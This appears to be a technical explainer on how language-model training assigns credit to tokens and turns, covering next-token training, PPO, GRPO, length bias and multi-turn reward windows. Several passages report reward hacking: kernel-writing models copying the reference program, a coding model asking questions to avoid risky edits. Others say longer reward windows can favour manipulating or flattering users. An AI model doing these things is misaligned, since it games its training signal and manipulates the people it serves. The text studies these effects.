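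Rhyming couplets gave weaker results. Changing the rhyme that the larger models were preparing changed the line's last word about 40% of the time, but the words before it didn't fit the new rhyme any better. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that planning several tokens ahead is rare even at 14 billion parameters. They contrast this with a 2025 finding by Lindsey and colleagues that Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku represented "rabbit" before writing a line that ended in that word, and that the representation shaped the rest of the line. Today's leading models are far larger than 14 billion parameters, so the Qwen results probably understate what those models do.

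Training can produce this kind of planning while crediting only the next token. A human author wrote "an" because "accountant" was coming, so a model has to anticipate "accountant" to predict "an" well, and the loss on "an" rewards it for doing so. Teacher forcing also limits the pressure to plan. If the model wrongly predicts "a", the training text still supplies "an", which makes "accountant" easy to predict. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that a model trained by reinforcement learning on its own outputs may face more pressure to plan, since it has to continue from its own mistakes.

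How far ahead a model computes depends on the task as well as the model's size. *Internal Planning in Language Models*, a 2025 paper, measured how much a model's computation before its first output token revealed about the tokens that followed. On text generated from a formal grammar, the information was mainly about the next few tokens. On a task that required more foresight, it extended much further, even in a model trained only to predict the next token.

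### Predicting several tokens at once

Many developers now add a loss for tokens beyond the next one. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) defines *multi-token prediction* as training k output heads to predict the next k tokens from the same preceding text and averaging their losses. Ordinary training is the case k = 1. With k = 4, the loss directly scores the computation at "is" in the sentence about Paris on predicting "Paris" and the three tokens after it. With k = 1, that computation could get credit for those three later tokens only if later positions used its hidden state. *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (2026) lists about a dozen recent models that use some form of the method, including ones from DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi.

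The effect on next-token prediction depends on the design. Mellum2's developers added one extra head with a loss weight of 0.1 and removed it after training. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) says that a test model had almost the same next-token loss with the head as without it, and better benchmark scores. *LightMTP* (2026) found that, at the scale it tested, training a model to anticipate more of the future eventually made it worse at predicting the next token. Another option is to train the model on the order in which upcoming tokens appear. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) reports that this beat both next-token and multi-token training on most tasks, in models of 340 million to 7 billion parameters.

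None of these losses rewards the model for influencing the text, because the targets still come from the data, although the inputs sometimes don't. An extra prediction module can also speed up a finished model by drafting several tokens ahead, with each draft after the first based on the module's own earlier predictions. *AngelSpec* (2026) therefore feeds the module's predictions back into it as inputs during training. This is an exception to teacher forcing, since a bad first prediction can raise the loss on the second.

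### Context length and packed documents

Credit can't reach back past the start of the training sequence. If a detective novel gives the first clue in one sequence and reveals the murderer in a later one, the loss on the murderer's name doesn't affect how the model processes the clue.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes typical limits for a model with 501 billion parameters. Initial training used 23.8 trillion tokens in sequences of about 16,000. The software split longer documents, at different points each time it reused them, and scattered the pieces through the training data. Later stages used 850 billion tokens in sequences of 32,000, then 100 billion in sequences of 512,000. Only about 0.4% of the tokens across all three stages were therefore in sequences long enough for credit to reach back hundreds of thousands of tokens. In the later stages, Reflection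 AI left out documents that were too long instead of splitting them.

Short documents create the opposite problem. To avoid wasting space, developers pack several into one sequence, such as a soup recipe followed by a Python file. If the Python tokens can attend to the recipe's hidden states, training credits the computation on the recipe for any help it gives in predicting the code. Developers can prevent this with an attention mask that stops each token from attending to other documents. The mask sets every entry that links two documents in the table of gradients above to zero.

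*Analysing The Impact of Sequence Composition on Language Model Pre-Training* (Zhao, Qu and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods in models with 1.3 billion parameters, using perplexity (*e* raised to the average loss, so lower is better). In sequences of about 2,000 tokens, blocking attention between documents lowered perplexity from 9.17 to 8.41 but slowed training by 4%. Packing related documents without blocking attention gave 8.55, which suggests that much of the harm came from irrelevant text. *KORMo* (2025), a report on a Korean model, also found a benefit from blocking, with an average benchmark score of 44.48% against 43.38% without it.

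Reflection AI blocks attention between documents and also masks the loss on each document's first token. The model would have to predict that token from the last position in the previous document, so without the mask, training would penalise it for failing to predict the start of an unrelated document, such as a Python file that follows a soup recipe.

### Fine-tuning masks over prompts and tool outputs

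Fine-tuning on sample conversations usually combines teacher forcing with the loss mask described earlier, as in *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023). So if the user complains about a sample reply in the next message, the update doesn't make that reply less likely.

*TriPhysBench* (2026) distinguishes a loss mask from an attention mask. When a loss mask covers the user's question, the answer tokens can still attend to the question, so their loss sends credit back to the computation on it. In the table of gradients, a loss mask deletes the columns for the user's tokens but leaves their rows. Training therefore rewards processing the question in a way that helps with the answer.

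It isn't clear that a weight of 0 on the prompt is best. *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (2024) proposed training on the prompt as well. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues, 2025) tested 35 combinations of prompt and reply weights on each of 15 model-dataset pairs. The usual weights, 0 on the prompt and 1 on the reply, never gave the best average score, and the best combination beat them by 6.55% on average. But Chatterjee and colleagues chose the best combination for each pair using the same benchmarks they used to measure the gain, which exaggerates it, and the improvement was under 5% in nine of the 15 pairs.

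For agents, developers also mask the outputs of tools. *Davinci-Tool* (2026) keeps these outputs in the context but leaves them out of the loss. The usual reason, given in *What Broke & Why* (2026), is that a model trained to write tool outputs will learn to make them up. Masks can also cover the assistant's own mistakes. Some training examples for *FaithEyes*, a 2026 system that answers questions about images, contain a faulty tool call followed by a corrected one. Its developers mask the faulty call but keep it in the context, so the model can learn to fix such a mistake without learning to make it.

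Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, challenge the usual treatment of tool outputs. They fine-tuned two Qwen-3 models on 50,000 records of agents working in a computer terminal, where about 45% of the tokens were the terminal's responses. One version of each model learned to predict only the agent's tokens, and the other also learned to predict the terminal's responses. The two versions performed similarly at first, but their performance differed after identical reinforcement learning.

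With 4 billion parameters, the version that had learned to predict the terminal's responses solved 7.2% of tasks on the first attempt, compared with 5.6% for the other. With 8 billion, it solved slightly fewer on the first attempt (11.0% against 12.3%) but more when given 16 attempts (27.0% against 23.6%). The usual mask also left the models worse at predicting the terminal's responses than they were before fine-tuning, which suggests that the indirect credit from later commands wasn't enough to maintain their knowledge of what commands do.

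Unmasking the responses credits the model for predicting that a command will print an error. It doesn't credit the model for choosing commands with predictable output, because the commands are already in the data. ECHO, another method that Zhang and colleagues tested, adds the prediction loss while the agent picks its own commands, but it doesn't credit those choices either. Its loss can improve the computation that goes into a command, but the derivative doesn't pass through the choice of command. If the developers put the same prediction score into the reward instead, the log-probability route would credit that choice, and the agent could get more reward by running commands that print nothing.

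## Reinforcement learning with one reward per response

When a model writes its own text during training, both the words it chooses and the computation behind them can receive credit. In the simplest setup, the model receives a prompt and writes one response, the response receives one score, and the episode ends. Every token's scored window therefore ends with the response.

### From InstructGPT to verifiable rewards

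OpenAI used this arrangement to train GPT-3, which only continued text, to follow instructions, and called the result InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how contractors ranked four to nine responses to the same prompt and a reward model learned to predict their choices. A one-point difference in the reward model's scores meant a predicted chance of about 73% that a contractor would prefer the higher-scoring response.

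Each reinforcement learning episode began with a random prompt from about 31,000 that customers had submitted. InstructGPT wrote a response, the reward model scored it, and the episode ended. In later tests, contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time.

Many developers now replace the reward model with a mechanical check where they can, a practice called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. For a mathematics problem, the reward might be 1 if the response contains the right final answer and 0 otherwise. As with InstructGPT, each episode is one response with one reward, but the response can be far longer. Responses were about 500 tokens long in InstructGPT's time, according to Zhang. DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 model trained with such checks, averaged about 23,000 tokens per response on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, because it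 reasoned at length before answering.

### One action or thousands

At the sequence level, the response is one action with one reward. At the token level, the reward is 0 until the last token. Both descriptions give the same basic update. For a response *y* to a prompt *x*, the logarithm turns the product of the tokens' probabilities into a sum, as it did for a whole episode:

log π(y | x) = log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + …

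If the whole response counts as one action, the update is the score R times the gradient of the response's log probability. If each token counts as an action and there is no discounting, the return from every token is R, so the update is R times the sum of the gradients of the tokens' log probabilities. The two updates are equal because the log probability of the response is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on the prompt and the tokens before it.

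The descriptions differ when a method treats tokens separately. PPO, for example, applies its 20% limit to each token's probability. Suppose several updates on the same batch make each token in a good 1,000-token response 0.1% more likely. No token is near the limit, but the response has become 2.7 times as likely (1.001¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 2.7).

GSPO, a method Lambert describes, applies one limit to the whole response, based on the average change per token. The upper limit is usually a rise of 0.04%, so GSPO would stop crediting this response entirely, while PPO would still credit every token.

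### What the score credits

The score credits every token in the response, including the reasoning and the end token. Suppose that partway through a problem, a model factors an equation half the time and guesses a root the other half. Factoring leads to a right answer 60% of the time and guessing 40%. With the average score of 0.5 as the baseline, every token in a right answer has an advantage of +0.5 and every token in a wrong one has −0.5. A lucky guess gets +0.5, but over many responses, factoring averages 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = +0.1 and guessing averages −0.1. The credit is therefore crude in any one response, but on average it reflects how much each choice helps.

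If the reward depends only on the final answer, clear reasoning gets the same score as confusing or misleading reasoning that leads to the same answer, so developers who care about the difference have to score it separately. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding model that started leaving long chains of reasoning in code comments during training. Cursor adds rewards for coding style and communication, and sometimes introduces new ones when it notices behaviour like this.

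The end token also earns credit, because ending the response is one of the model's actions. The version of PPO in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) subtracts a fixed amount from the score of any response that reaches the maximum length, which encourages the model to finish before the limit. Some developers instead mask these responses out of the update.

The user's reply doesn't affect the reward, because the episode ends before the user can respond. Suppose a user asks for "a report on sales" without saying which year. A clarifying question might lead to a much better report in the next turn, but training credits the question only for the score it gets by itself.

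Training also doesn't reward or penalize the model for what people do with an answer outside the chat. If someone sends a marketing email that the model drafted and loses a customer, no score changes. A rater might prefer a draft because it seems likely to win customers, but the update then depends on the rater's forecast, not on what happens after the email is sent. Such forecasts can be hard to make. As part of their evaluation, Ouyang and colleagues at first asked contractors whether outputs were potentially harmful, but they dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the outputs.

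If a training prompt contains a user's question, the assistant's answer and a follow-up question, only the new response receives credit for the score. The earlier answer receives none, even if the same model wrote it and it caused the follow-up, because a loss mask covers the prompt, as in fine-tuning. Training still affects how the model reads the earlier turns when it writes the new response.

### How PPO distributes the score

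PPO uses a second network, called the value function, to predict returns. These predictions give tokens different advantages. If the predicted return rises after a token, that token probably helped. Ouyang and colleagues initialized their value function as a copy of the reward model.

Let δ be the change in the prediction from one token to the next, plus any reward that arrives in between. After the last token there is nothing left to predict, so only the reward counts. Without discounting, PPO's usual advantage for a token is

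A = δ₀ + λδ₁ + λ²δ₂ + …

where δ₀ is the change at that token, δ₁ the change at the next one, and λ is a setting from 0 to 1. As an example, take a wrong solution with a final score of 0, and treat each of its three stages as one token:

| Stage | Prediction before | Prediction or score after | Advantage, λ = 0 | λ = 0.95 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets up the right equation | 0.5 | 0.8 | +0.30 | −0.45 | −0.50 |
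| Drops a minus sign | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.60 | −0.79 | −0.80 |
| States a wrong answer | 0.2 | 0 | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.20 |

With λ = 0, the first stage gets a positive advantage because the predicted score rose, even though the answer was wrong. With λ = 1, each stage's advantage is the final score minus the prediction before that stage, so all three advantages are negative. In every case, the stage that dropped the minus sign gets the largest penalty.

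Lambert gives 0.95 as a common value of λ. Since λ applies once per token, a change in the prediction 100 tokens later has a weight of about 0.6% (0.95¹⁰⁰). The credit for early tokens in a long response therefore depends much more on the value function's predictions than on the actual score. This doesn't change the average update if the predictions are accurate, because the prediction just after a token already includes that token's expected effect on the final score, but inaccurate predictions give early tokens the wrong credit.

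### Why GRPO gives every token the same advantage

The value function is hard to train and takes a lot of compute to run. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper in which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced GRPO, notes that the value function is typically about as large as the model being trained. The value function also has to make a prediction at every token, although usually only the last token gets a reward.

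GRPO replaces it with the average score of a group of answers to the same question. DeepSeek sampled 64 answers per question. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which changes the advantages in the earlier example of four attempts to fix a bug to about +1.73 for the success and −0.58 for each failure.

Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage because the method compares only complete answers to the same prompt. Estimating how well the model was doing halfway through would require a value function or new samples from that point. The shared advantage is noisier than a good token-level estimate, but the noise averages out over many responses.

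*VeriGate* (2026) notes that if all the answers in a group get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. This happens when a problem is too hard or too easy for the model.

Developers can also keep comparing responses within a group but give the tokens in each response different advantages. *DeepSeekMath* tested a version in which a reward model scored each reasoning step, and each token's advantage was the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onwards. If three steps scored +1, −0.5 and −1, their tokens would get −0.5, −1.5 and −1. *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) varies the advantage without extra scores, using how uncertain the model was at each token, and keeps the average over the response the same.

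### How dividing by length rewards long wrong answers

The original GRPO also divides each response's loss by its number of tokens. Suppose half the answers in a group are right. The average and the standard deviation are then both 0.5, so a right answer has an advantage of +1 and a wrong one has −1. The table shows the credit per token for answers of 100 and 1,000 tokens:

| Answer | Tokens | Advantage | Divided by the answer's own length | Divided by 1,000 |
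|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 100 | −1 | −0.01 | −0.001 |
| Wrong | 1,000 | −1 | −0.001 | −0.001 |
| Right | 100 | +1 | +0.01 | +0.001 |
| Right | 1,000 | +1 | +0.001 | +0.001 |

Dividing by each answer's own length penalises each token of the long wrong answer only a tenth as much as each token of the short one. Both answers then have a total of −1 to share among their tokens, whereas the correct update applies the full advantage of −1 to every token, because it multiplies the advantage by the gradient of the whole response's log-probability, which is a sum over tokens. Dividing by length therefore has the same effect as changing the advantage from −1 to −0.001 for the long wrong answer and to −0.01 for the short one.

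The model decides when to stop, so it can influence this divisor. Training then favours longer answers among the wrong ones and shorter answers among the right ones, although the reward doesn't depend on length.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) identified this bias and proposed a correction called Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"). Dr. GRPO divides by a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens allowed, instead of each response's length, as in the last column of the table. It also doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

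A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on competition mathematics gave longer responses as its rewards rose, both with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO. With GRPO, responses kept growing after the improvement in reward had slowed, while Dr. GRPO kept their length under control. Dr. GRPO's wrong answers on test problems were also much shorter than GRPO's.

Liu and colleagues argue that the length bias may explain part of the steady growth in response length during the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a version of R1 trained by reinforcement learning without fine-tuning first. Many researchers took this growth as a sign that the model was learning to reflect on its work. Liu and colleagues' experiment removed both divisions at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the length bias. But *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found a related pattern with a simpler fine-tuning method, which produced longer outputs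 when trained on both right and wrong answers than on right answers alone.

The bias is older than GRPO. Liu and colleagues checked five open-source implementations of PPO, and all of them divided the loss by response length, although PPO's formula doesn't include this division. They suspect that developers carried the habit over from pretraining, where every sequence has the same length and the division is harmless.

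Another correction is to divide by the total number of tokens in the batch. With one wrong answer of 100 tokens and one of 1,000, every token then gets −1/1,100, or about −0.0009. *PrAg-PO* (2026) reports that most training libraries, including TRL, verl and slime, now use this approach. The total token count is close to constant in a large enough batch, so *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) treats dividing by it as harmless, unlike dividing by each response's length. Lambert warns that the balance between long and short answers can still shift when software processes a batch in several pieces and adds up the gradients.

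*Structure Over Scale* (2026) uses Dr. GRPO's length correction to avoid penalising longer reasoning. This fits the table, where dividing by length gives each token of a long right answer only a tenth of the credit.

### Length in Composer 2

Cursor dropped both divisions when it trained Composer 2, citing Dr. GRPO. It objected to dividing by the standard deviation because this greatly magnifies small differences in behaviour when every attempt in a group is equally correct. For example, if four attempts all pass and score 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 and 1.01 because one has slightly better style, GRPO gives the last an advantage of +1.73, the same as it gives the only attempt in four to fix a bug. Without the division, the advantage for better style is 0.0075.

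Cursor did want Composer 2 to avoid wasted effort, so it put a length penalty in the reward, where it applies to right and wrong answers alike:

C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

Here x is a weighted total of the effort spent, including reasoning tokens, tool calls and turns, and k and q set the shape of the curve. If k is 1 and q is 0.5, increasing x from 0 to 3 raises the penalty by 2 points, while increasing x from 99 to 102 raises it by only about 0.3. Cursor chose this shape because extra effort is more noticeable on an easy request than on a task that already needs hundreds of tool calls. The model learned to make several tool calls at once, among other efficient habits.

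Other developers have adopted only part of Dr. GRPO. The code for *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (November 2026) averages the loss over tokens but still divides advantages by the standard deviation.

### The drift penalty as a second reward

A reward model is most reliable on text like the text it learned from. If training changes a model's writing too much, the model may find odd responses that score well but that people would dislike. The drift penalty mentioned earlier guards against this by comparing the model with a *reference model*, usually a frozen copy from the start of reinforcement learning. For each token, the penalty is

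β × (log π(token) − log π_ref(token))

where π_ref is the reference model's probability and β sets the strength. The average of the difference in brackets is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. If the reference model gives "Certainly" a probability of 0.1 and the current model gives it 0.4, the difference is log 4, or about 1.39. With β = 0.05, the value used in most of the experiments in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), choosing "Certainly" costs about 0.07. A token that has become less likely earns a small bonus instead, but the average penalty can't fall below zero.

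In PPO, as in InstructGPT, each token's reward includes its own penalty, and the last token's reward also includes the score. Each token's return therefore includes the whole score, but only the penalties from that token onwards. Suppose a response has three tokens whose differences are 0.2, 1.0 and 0.5. With a score of 1 and β = 0.1, their returns are 0.83, 0.85 and 0.95.

Moving the penalty elsewhere changes its window. RLOO, the method that uses the average of the other responses as its baseline, adds up the penalties and subtracts the total from the response's score. GRPO, as *DeepSeekMath* defines it, puts the penalty in the loss. For the same three tokens, the drift that counts against each choice, before multiplying by β, is:

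| Where the penalty goes | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each token's reward (PPO) | 1.7 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| The response's total score (RLOO) | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| The loss (GRPO, with exact derivatives) | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The first two rows give the same update on average, because drift that happened before a choice cancels out. The third row differs because, as explained earlier, the derivative can't pass back through the choice of a token. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives the PPO and GRPO rows together.

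Suppose training has changed how a model writes proofs but hardly changed its ordinary prose. A penalty in the reward counts all the drift in a proof against the word that commits the response to writing it, while a penalty in the loss may count almost nothing against that word. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) therefore says the loss version gives only part of the gradient of the response's total drift, and warns that one noise-reducing version doesn't give even that part.

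Use of the drift penalty now varies with the kind of reward. In *Lecture 3*, Lambert calls the penalty critical when a reward model gives the score, but says that developers often weaken or remove it when they can check answers directly. Liu and colleagues left it out for that reason, which also saved the memory needed for a reference model. Without the penalty, the objective no longer keeps the wording of the model's reasoning close to the reference model's, so training with a reward for right answers can change that wording in any way that doesn't lower the score. Cursor kept a drift penalty for Composer 2, even though many of its tasks involve code that software can test.

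The training objective for InstructGPT's final version had a further term, which trained the model to predict ordinary pretraining text alongside its reinforcement learning. Ouyang and colleagues added it because reinforcement learning had worsened the model's performance on some standard language tasks. This term credits predictions on fixed text, so it has the same windows as next-token training, and the model's responses cannot affect it.

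## Conversations of several turns and how far reward is carried back

If each response is its own episode, a clarifying question is credited only with its own score. Training on whole conversations can also credit the question for the better answer that follows, depending on how developers assign the conversation's scores to its replies.

### When asking pays

The earlier request for "a report on sales" doesn't specify a year. If the assistant guesses the year and answers at once, it gets a reward of 0.6 on that turn but only 0.2 on the next, because the guess is often wrong and the user has to complain. If it asks which year the user means, it gets 0.3 on that turn and 0.9 on the next.

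| Scored window of the first reply | Answer at once | Ask first | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| This turn only | 0.6 | 0.3 | Answering |
| Both turns, γ = 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.66 | Answering |
| Both turns, γ = 0.8 | 0.76 | 1.02 | Asking |
| Both turns, γ = 1 | 0.8 | 1.2 | Asking |

The preference flips at γ = 3/7, or about 0.43, where 0.6 + 0.2γ = 0.3 + 0.9γ. For a single-weight model that starts at even odds, the gradient towards asking is 0.25 × (0.3 − 0.6) = −0.075 with the one-turn window and 0.25 × (1.2 − 0.8) = +0.1 with the undiscounted two-turn window.

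These discounts apply once per turn. If they applied once per token, even γ = 0.998 would make training favour answering when the next score came 500 tokens later.

A careful rater can't easily fix this by scoring single replies. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Lang, Calandriello and colleagues, 2024) points out that users usually want a direct answer, but that a question may be better when the chatbot lacks information. The rater can't tell which is better without seeing how the user replies and what the chatbot does next.

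### What each design makes profitable

The simplest design scores each turn alone. Training then rewards the model only for effects that show up in that turn's score. It doesn't reward finding out what the user wants or leaving code that is easy to extend, and it doesn't penalize a reply that confuses the user later. It also doesn't reward manipulating the user's next message.

When a turn is rewarded with a discounted sum of later scores, training rewards any effect on the user or the environment that raises those scores. Asking useful questions and keeping files tidy can raise them, but so can steering the user towards easier requests or lowering the user's expectations. If the scores are positive ratings, an undiscounted sum also rewards the model for prolonging the conversation. For example, five turns rated 0.5 add up to 2.5, while two turns rated 0.9 add up to 1.8.

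Developers can instead score the final result and give every turn that score. Training then rewards the model for whatever improves the result, and ten tedious questions reduce its reward only if they lower the final score. In one of Lang and colleagues' test environments, a model plays a car dealer and its reward is the sale price. Training therefore rewards every message that makes the customer willing to pay more, including an opening price that would look unreasonable by itself.

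The fourth design replaces later rewards with a learned prediction of them. Training then rewards any effect that raises the prediction, whether or not the predicted outcome occurs.

### Kevin and early drafts

Programmers who write GPU kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips, usually improve them over many drafts. In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model to work this way. It wrote a kernel, received test results and timings, and tried again. An incorrect kernel scored 0, and a correct one scored 0.3 plus its speed relative to a reference program. A correct kernel at half the reference speed therefore scored 0.8.

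As an example, take a run whose first kernel is wrong, whose second is correct at half speed, and whose third is correct at double speed. Four of the designs that Baronio and colleagues considered would give these rewards:

| Design | First kernel | Second kernel | Third kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each kernel's own score | 0 | 0.80 | 2.30 |
| Best score in the run, for every turn | 2.30 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
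| Discounted sum of scores from this turn on, γ = 0.4 | 0.69 | 1.72 | 2.30 |
| Largest discounted score from this turn on, γ = 0.4 | 0.37 | 0.92 | 2.30 |

Scoring each turn by its own kernel did not reward flawed drafts for leading to fast kernels. Giving every turn the best score ignored what each turn had contributed. Baronio and colleagues chose the discounted sum with γ = 0.4, which did worse than the alternatives on the first turn but improved the most over eight turns. A sum rewards the model for writing several good kernels, whereas a maximum rewards it for one very fast kernel and barely penalizes failed experiments along the way.

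They also trained a version on single attempts. Each model then had 128 attempts per task, divided in different ways. The table gives the speed of the best kernel relative to the reference, averaged over 100 new tasks:

| Use of the 128 attempts | Trained on several turns | Trained on single turns |
|---|---|---|
| 128 runs of one turn | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| 32 runs of four turns | 1.02 | 0.81 |
| 16 runs of eight turns | 1.10 | 0.85 |

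The single-turn model was slightly better at first attempts, as expected from its shorter window, and the multi-turn model was better at revising. But only the multi-turn model was trained with test feedback, so the longer window may not explain the whole difference.

The longer window also rewarded the model for writing useful summaries. To save space, the software deleted the model's reasoning after each turn and kept a summary the model had written. The score measures only the kernel, so a one-turn window wouldn't reward a summary for helping with the next draft, but the discounted sum does. The sum would also reward the turns that led up to a later cheat. Baronio and colleagues did see cheating, such as models that copied the reference program, and gave those responses a score of 0.

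### Questions that earn nothing directly

*UserRL* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of assigning reward in conversations with simulated users. In one of its eight environments, the model has to guess what the user is thinking of, and its questions earn no reward even though they narrow down the possibilities. When each turn received only its own reward, training quickly collapsed.

In the other designs, later rewards also count toward a turn's credit. Two of them gave every turn in a conversation equal credit and differed in how they scored the conversation. For an 8-billion-parameter model, adding up the rewards led to an average test score of 0.508, while discounting each reward by how late in the conversation it arrived led to 0.565. For a 4-billion-parameter model, the scores were 0.466 and 0.527. The discount changes the objective because it favors getting results in fewer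 turns, yet it also improved the test score, which was not discounted.

Crediting each turn with its own discounted later rewards scored 0.554 for the larger model and 0.490 for the smaller, no better than equal credit. But in Kevin, giving every turn the same score worked less well. The difference may come from the tasks, since every kernel has a meaningful score of its own, while a question's own reward is often zero whether it was insightful or irrelevant. Qian and colleagues conclude that simple rules based on timing can't identify which turns helped, and that assigning credit better may require signals specific to each task.

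One of the environments rewards the model for changing a simulated user's opinion through argument. Carrying reward back to earlier turns also rewards the messages that prepare the user for a later argument. Whether that is desirable depends on what the developers want the model to do to its users, which they can't determine by choosing a discount factor.

### Judging whole conversations

In 2024, Lang and colleagues tested conversation-level feedback with a model that plays a teacher. At the start, the teacher doesn't know how the student prefers to learn, such as through discussion or hands-on activities. A judge model compared two complete lessons, and a reward model learned to predict its choices. A value function then helped carry the final reward back to each turn.

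The baseline for conversation-level training was training in which the judge chose between two replies at a single turn. The judge preferred the lessons from conversation-level training 82% of the time when the teachers had 3 billion parameters, but only 55% of the time when they had 770 million. The same judge had supplied the training preferences, so these results measure how well each method matched the judge's preferences, not how much a student would learn.

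Another version continued the lesson to the end from each of the two replies before the judge chose between them. Conversation-level training still beat this version 59% of the time, according to a smaller judge. Lang and colleagues suggest that the labels went out of date because they reflected how the teacher would have continued before training changed it.

### One reply scored on simulated later turns

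A short window is misleading when a reply's label depends on how the conversation continues. The training code may show one reply and one score, but the score already reflects later turns.

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, used this method on factual questions that different people interpret differently. If half of the users who ask about "football" mean the American game and half mean soccer, a direct answer satisfies only half of them. To score a clarifying question, the software simulates each user's response, lets the model answer, and checks whether that answer is the one the user expected. If every user gets the expected answer, the clarifying question is labelled as preferred. Ties go to the direct answer, which discourages needless questions. Compared with labels based on single replies, these labels improved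 a combined measure of correct and complete answers by 4–5% across three base models.

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to writing, coding and mathematics. To score a candidate reply, the software continues the conversation with a simulated user for up to *w* further turns, and averages the scores of several such continuations. Each score combines success at the task with a judge model's rating of how engaging the conversation was, minus a penalty for length.

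In one case, a user wanted code to split a text file into words. One reply made assumptions and wrote the code, while the other asked about the user's needs. A judge that looked only at the immediate reply preferred the code, even though the code was wrong. When the score also took later turns into account (*w* = 2 or 3), the question scored much higher.

Setting *w* to 0 removes the future turns but keeps the scoring rule, so comparing longer windows with *w* = 0 isolates the effect of the window. On a document-editing task, longer windows generally produced better documents and more efficient conversations than *w* = 0. In a study with 201 people, the trained 8-billion-parameter model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time people spent by 10.4%.

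The same training also led the model to ask unnecessary questions. On a separate set of questions, it asked for clarification in 53% of ambiguous cases, up from 16% before training, but also in 28% of unambiguous cases, up from 10%. Some people in the study complained that it asked for information they had already given. Asking can even increase a model's reward by letting it avoid work, as when Cursor's coding model learned to put off risky edits by asking questions.

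This kind of training rewards a model for its effect on the simulated user, who may react differently from a real one. In Qian and colleagues' guessing game, for example, simulated users mostly gave answers such as "yes" or "no", while real people volunteered hints. The researchers' 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.78 with real people and 0.56 with simulated users.

### How a learned value extends the window

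A value function can bring in later effects without simulating any further turns. Methods that use one often compute the credit for a reply in the way that PPO does for a token when λ = 0:

credit = r + γV(next) − V(now)

where r is the reward for this turn, V(now) is the predicted return before the reply, and V(next) is the predicted return after the user has responded. V(now) is a baseline, so it cancels on average. V(next) depends on the reply and stands in for all the rewards that the update doesn't wait for.

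In the sales example with γ = 1, an accurate V(next) is 0.9 after the question and 0.2 after the direct answer. If the model is equally likely to ask or answer, V(now) is 1.0. Asking then gets a credit of 0.3 + 0.9 − 1.0 = +0.2, and answering gets 0.6 + 0.2 − 1.0 = −0.2. The update uses the reward from only one turn, yet it favours asking, as the two-turn window does.

The value function can also learn about distant rewards from short stretches of conversation. Zhang's survey describes AgentPRM, which trains its value function by moving each prediction towards the current reward plus the next prediction. Suppose a three-turn conversation earns a reward of 1 at the end, every prediction starts at 0, and each update moves a prediction all the way to its target. On the first pass through the conversation, only the third turn's prediction rises to 1. The second turn's prediction rises on the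 next pass, and the first turn's on the pass after that. The final reward then affects the credit for the first reply, even though each update used a prediction from at most one turn ahead.

A reward model can also extend the window of consequences that training rewards, even when each episode has only one reply. Suppose a company trains a reward model to predict, from a single reply, whether the user will still be a subscriber in a month. In the code, each episode is still a prompt, a reply, a score and a reset. But training makes replies more likely if they resemble ones that kept people subscribed, so it rewards flattery if flattery kept people subscribed. An overseer who scores replies by their expected consequences can extend the window in a similar way.

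Errors in the prediction can change what training favours. If the value function predicts 0.4 after the clarifying question when the true figure is 0.9, asking appears to be worth 0.7 in total and answering 0.8, so training favours answering. Finding the effective window therefore requires checking what data the value function or reward model learned from, and how long after each reply those data extend.

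### Turn-level methods that change the objective

Zhang surveys 56 methods for assigning credit, published up to July 2026, and warns that such methods sometimes redefine the reward implicitly. The earlier test for baselines can detect this. If the quantity a method subtracts depends on the chosen reply, the method may have changed what training favours.

| Method | What determines a turn's credit | Effect on the average update |
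|---|---|---|
| GiGPO | How the attempt did compared with others that reached the same state | Subtracting the average only reduces noise |
| ArCHer | A learned prediction of the return after each reply | None if the predictions are accurate |
| SPA-RL | The rise in predicted progress during the turn | None if the predictions are accurate |
| IGPO | The rise in the logarithm of the predicted chance of success | Changes the objective |
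| PURE | The worst score from this step onwards | Changes the objective |

SPA-RL and IGPO look similar but behave differently. SPA-RL's progress score ends at the actual reward, so if the code adds up the score's increases from a given turn to the end, it gets the reward minus the progress score before that turn. The subtracted score is a baseline, which is harmless even if the predictions are poor. The predictions need to be accurate only if each turn is credited with just its own increase.

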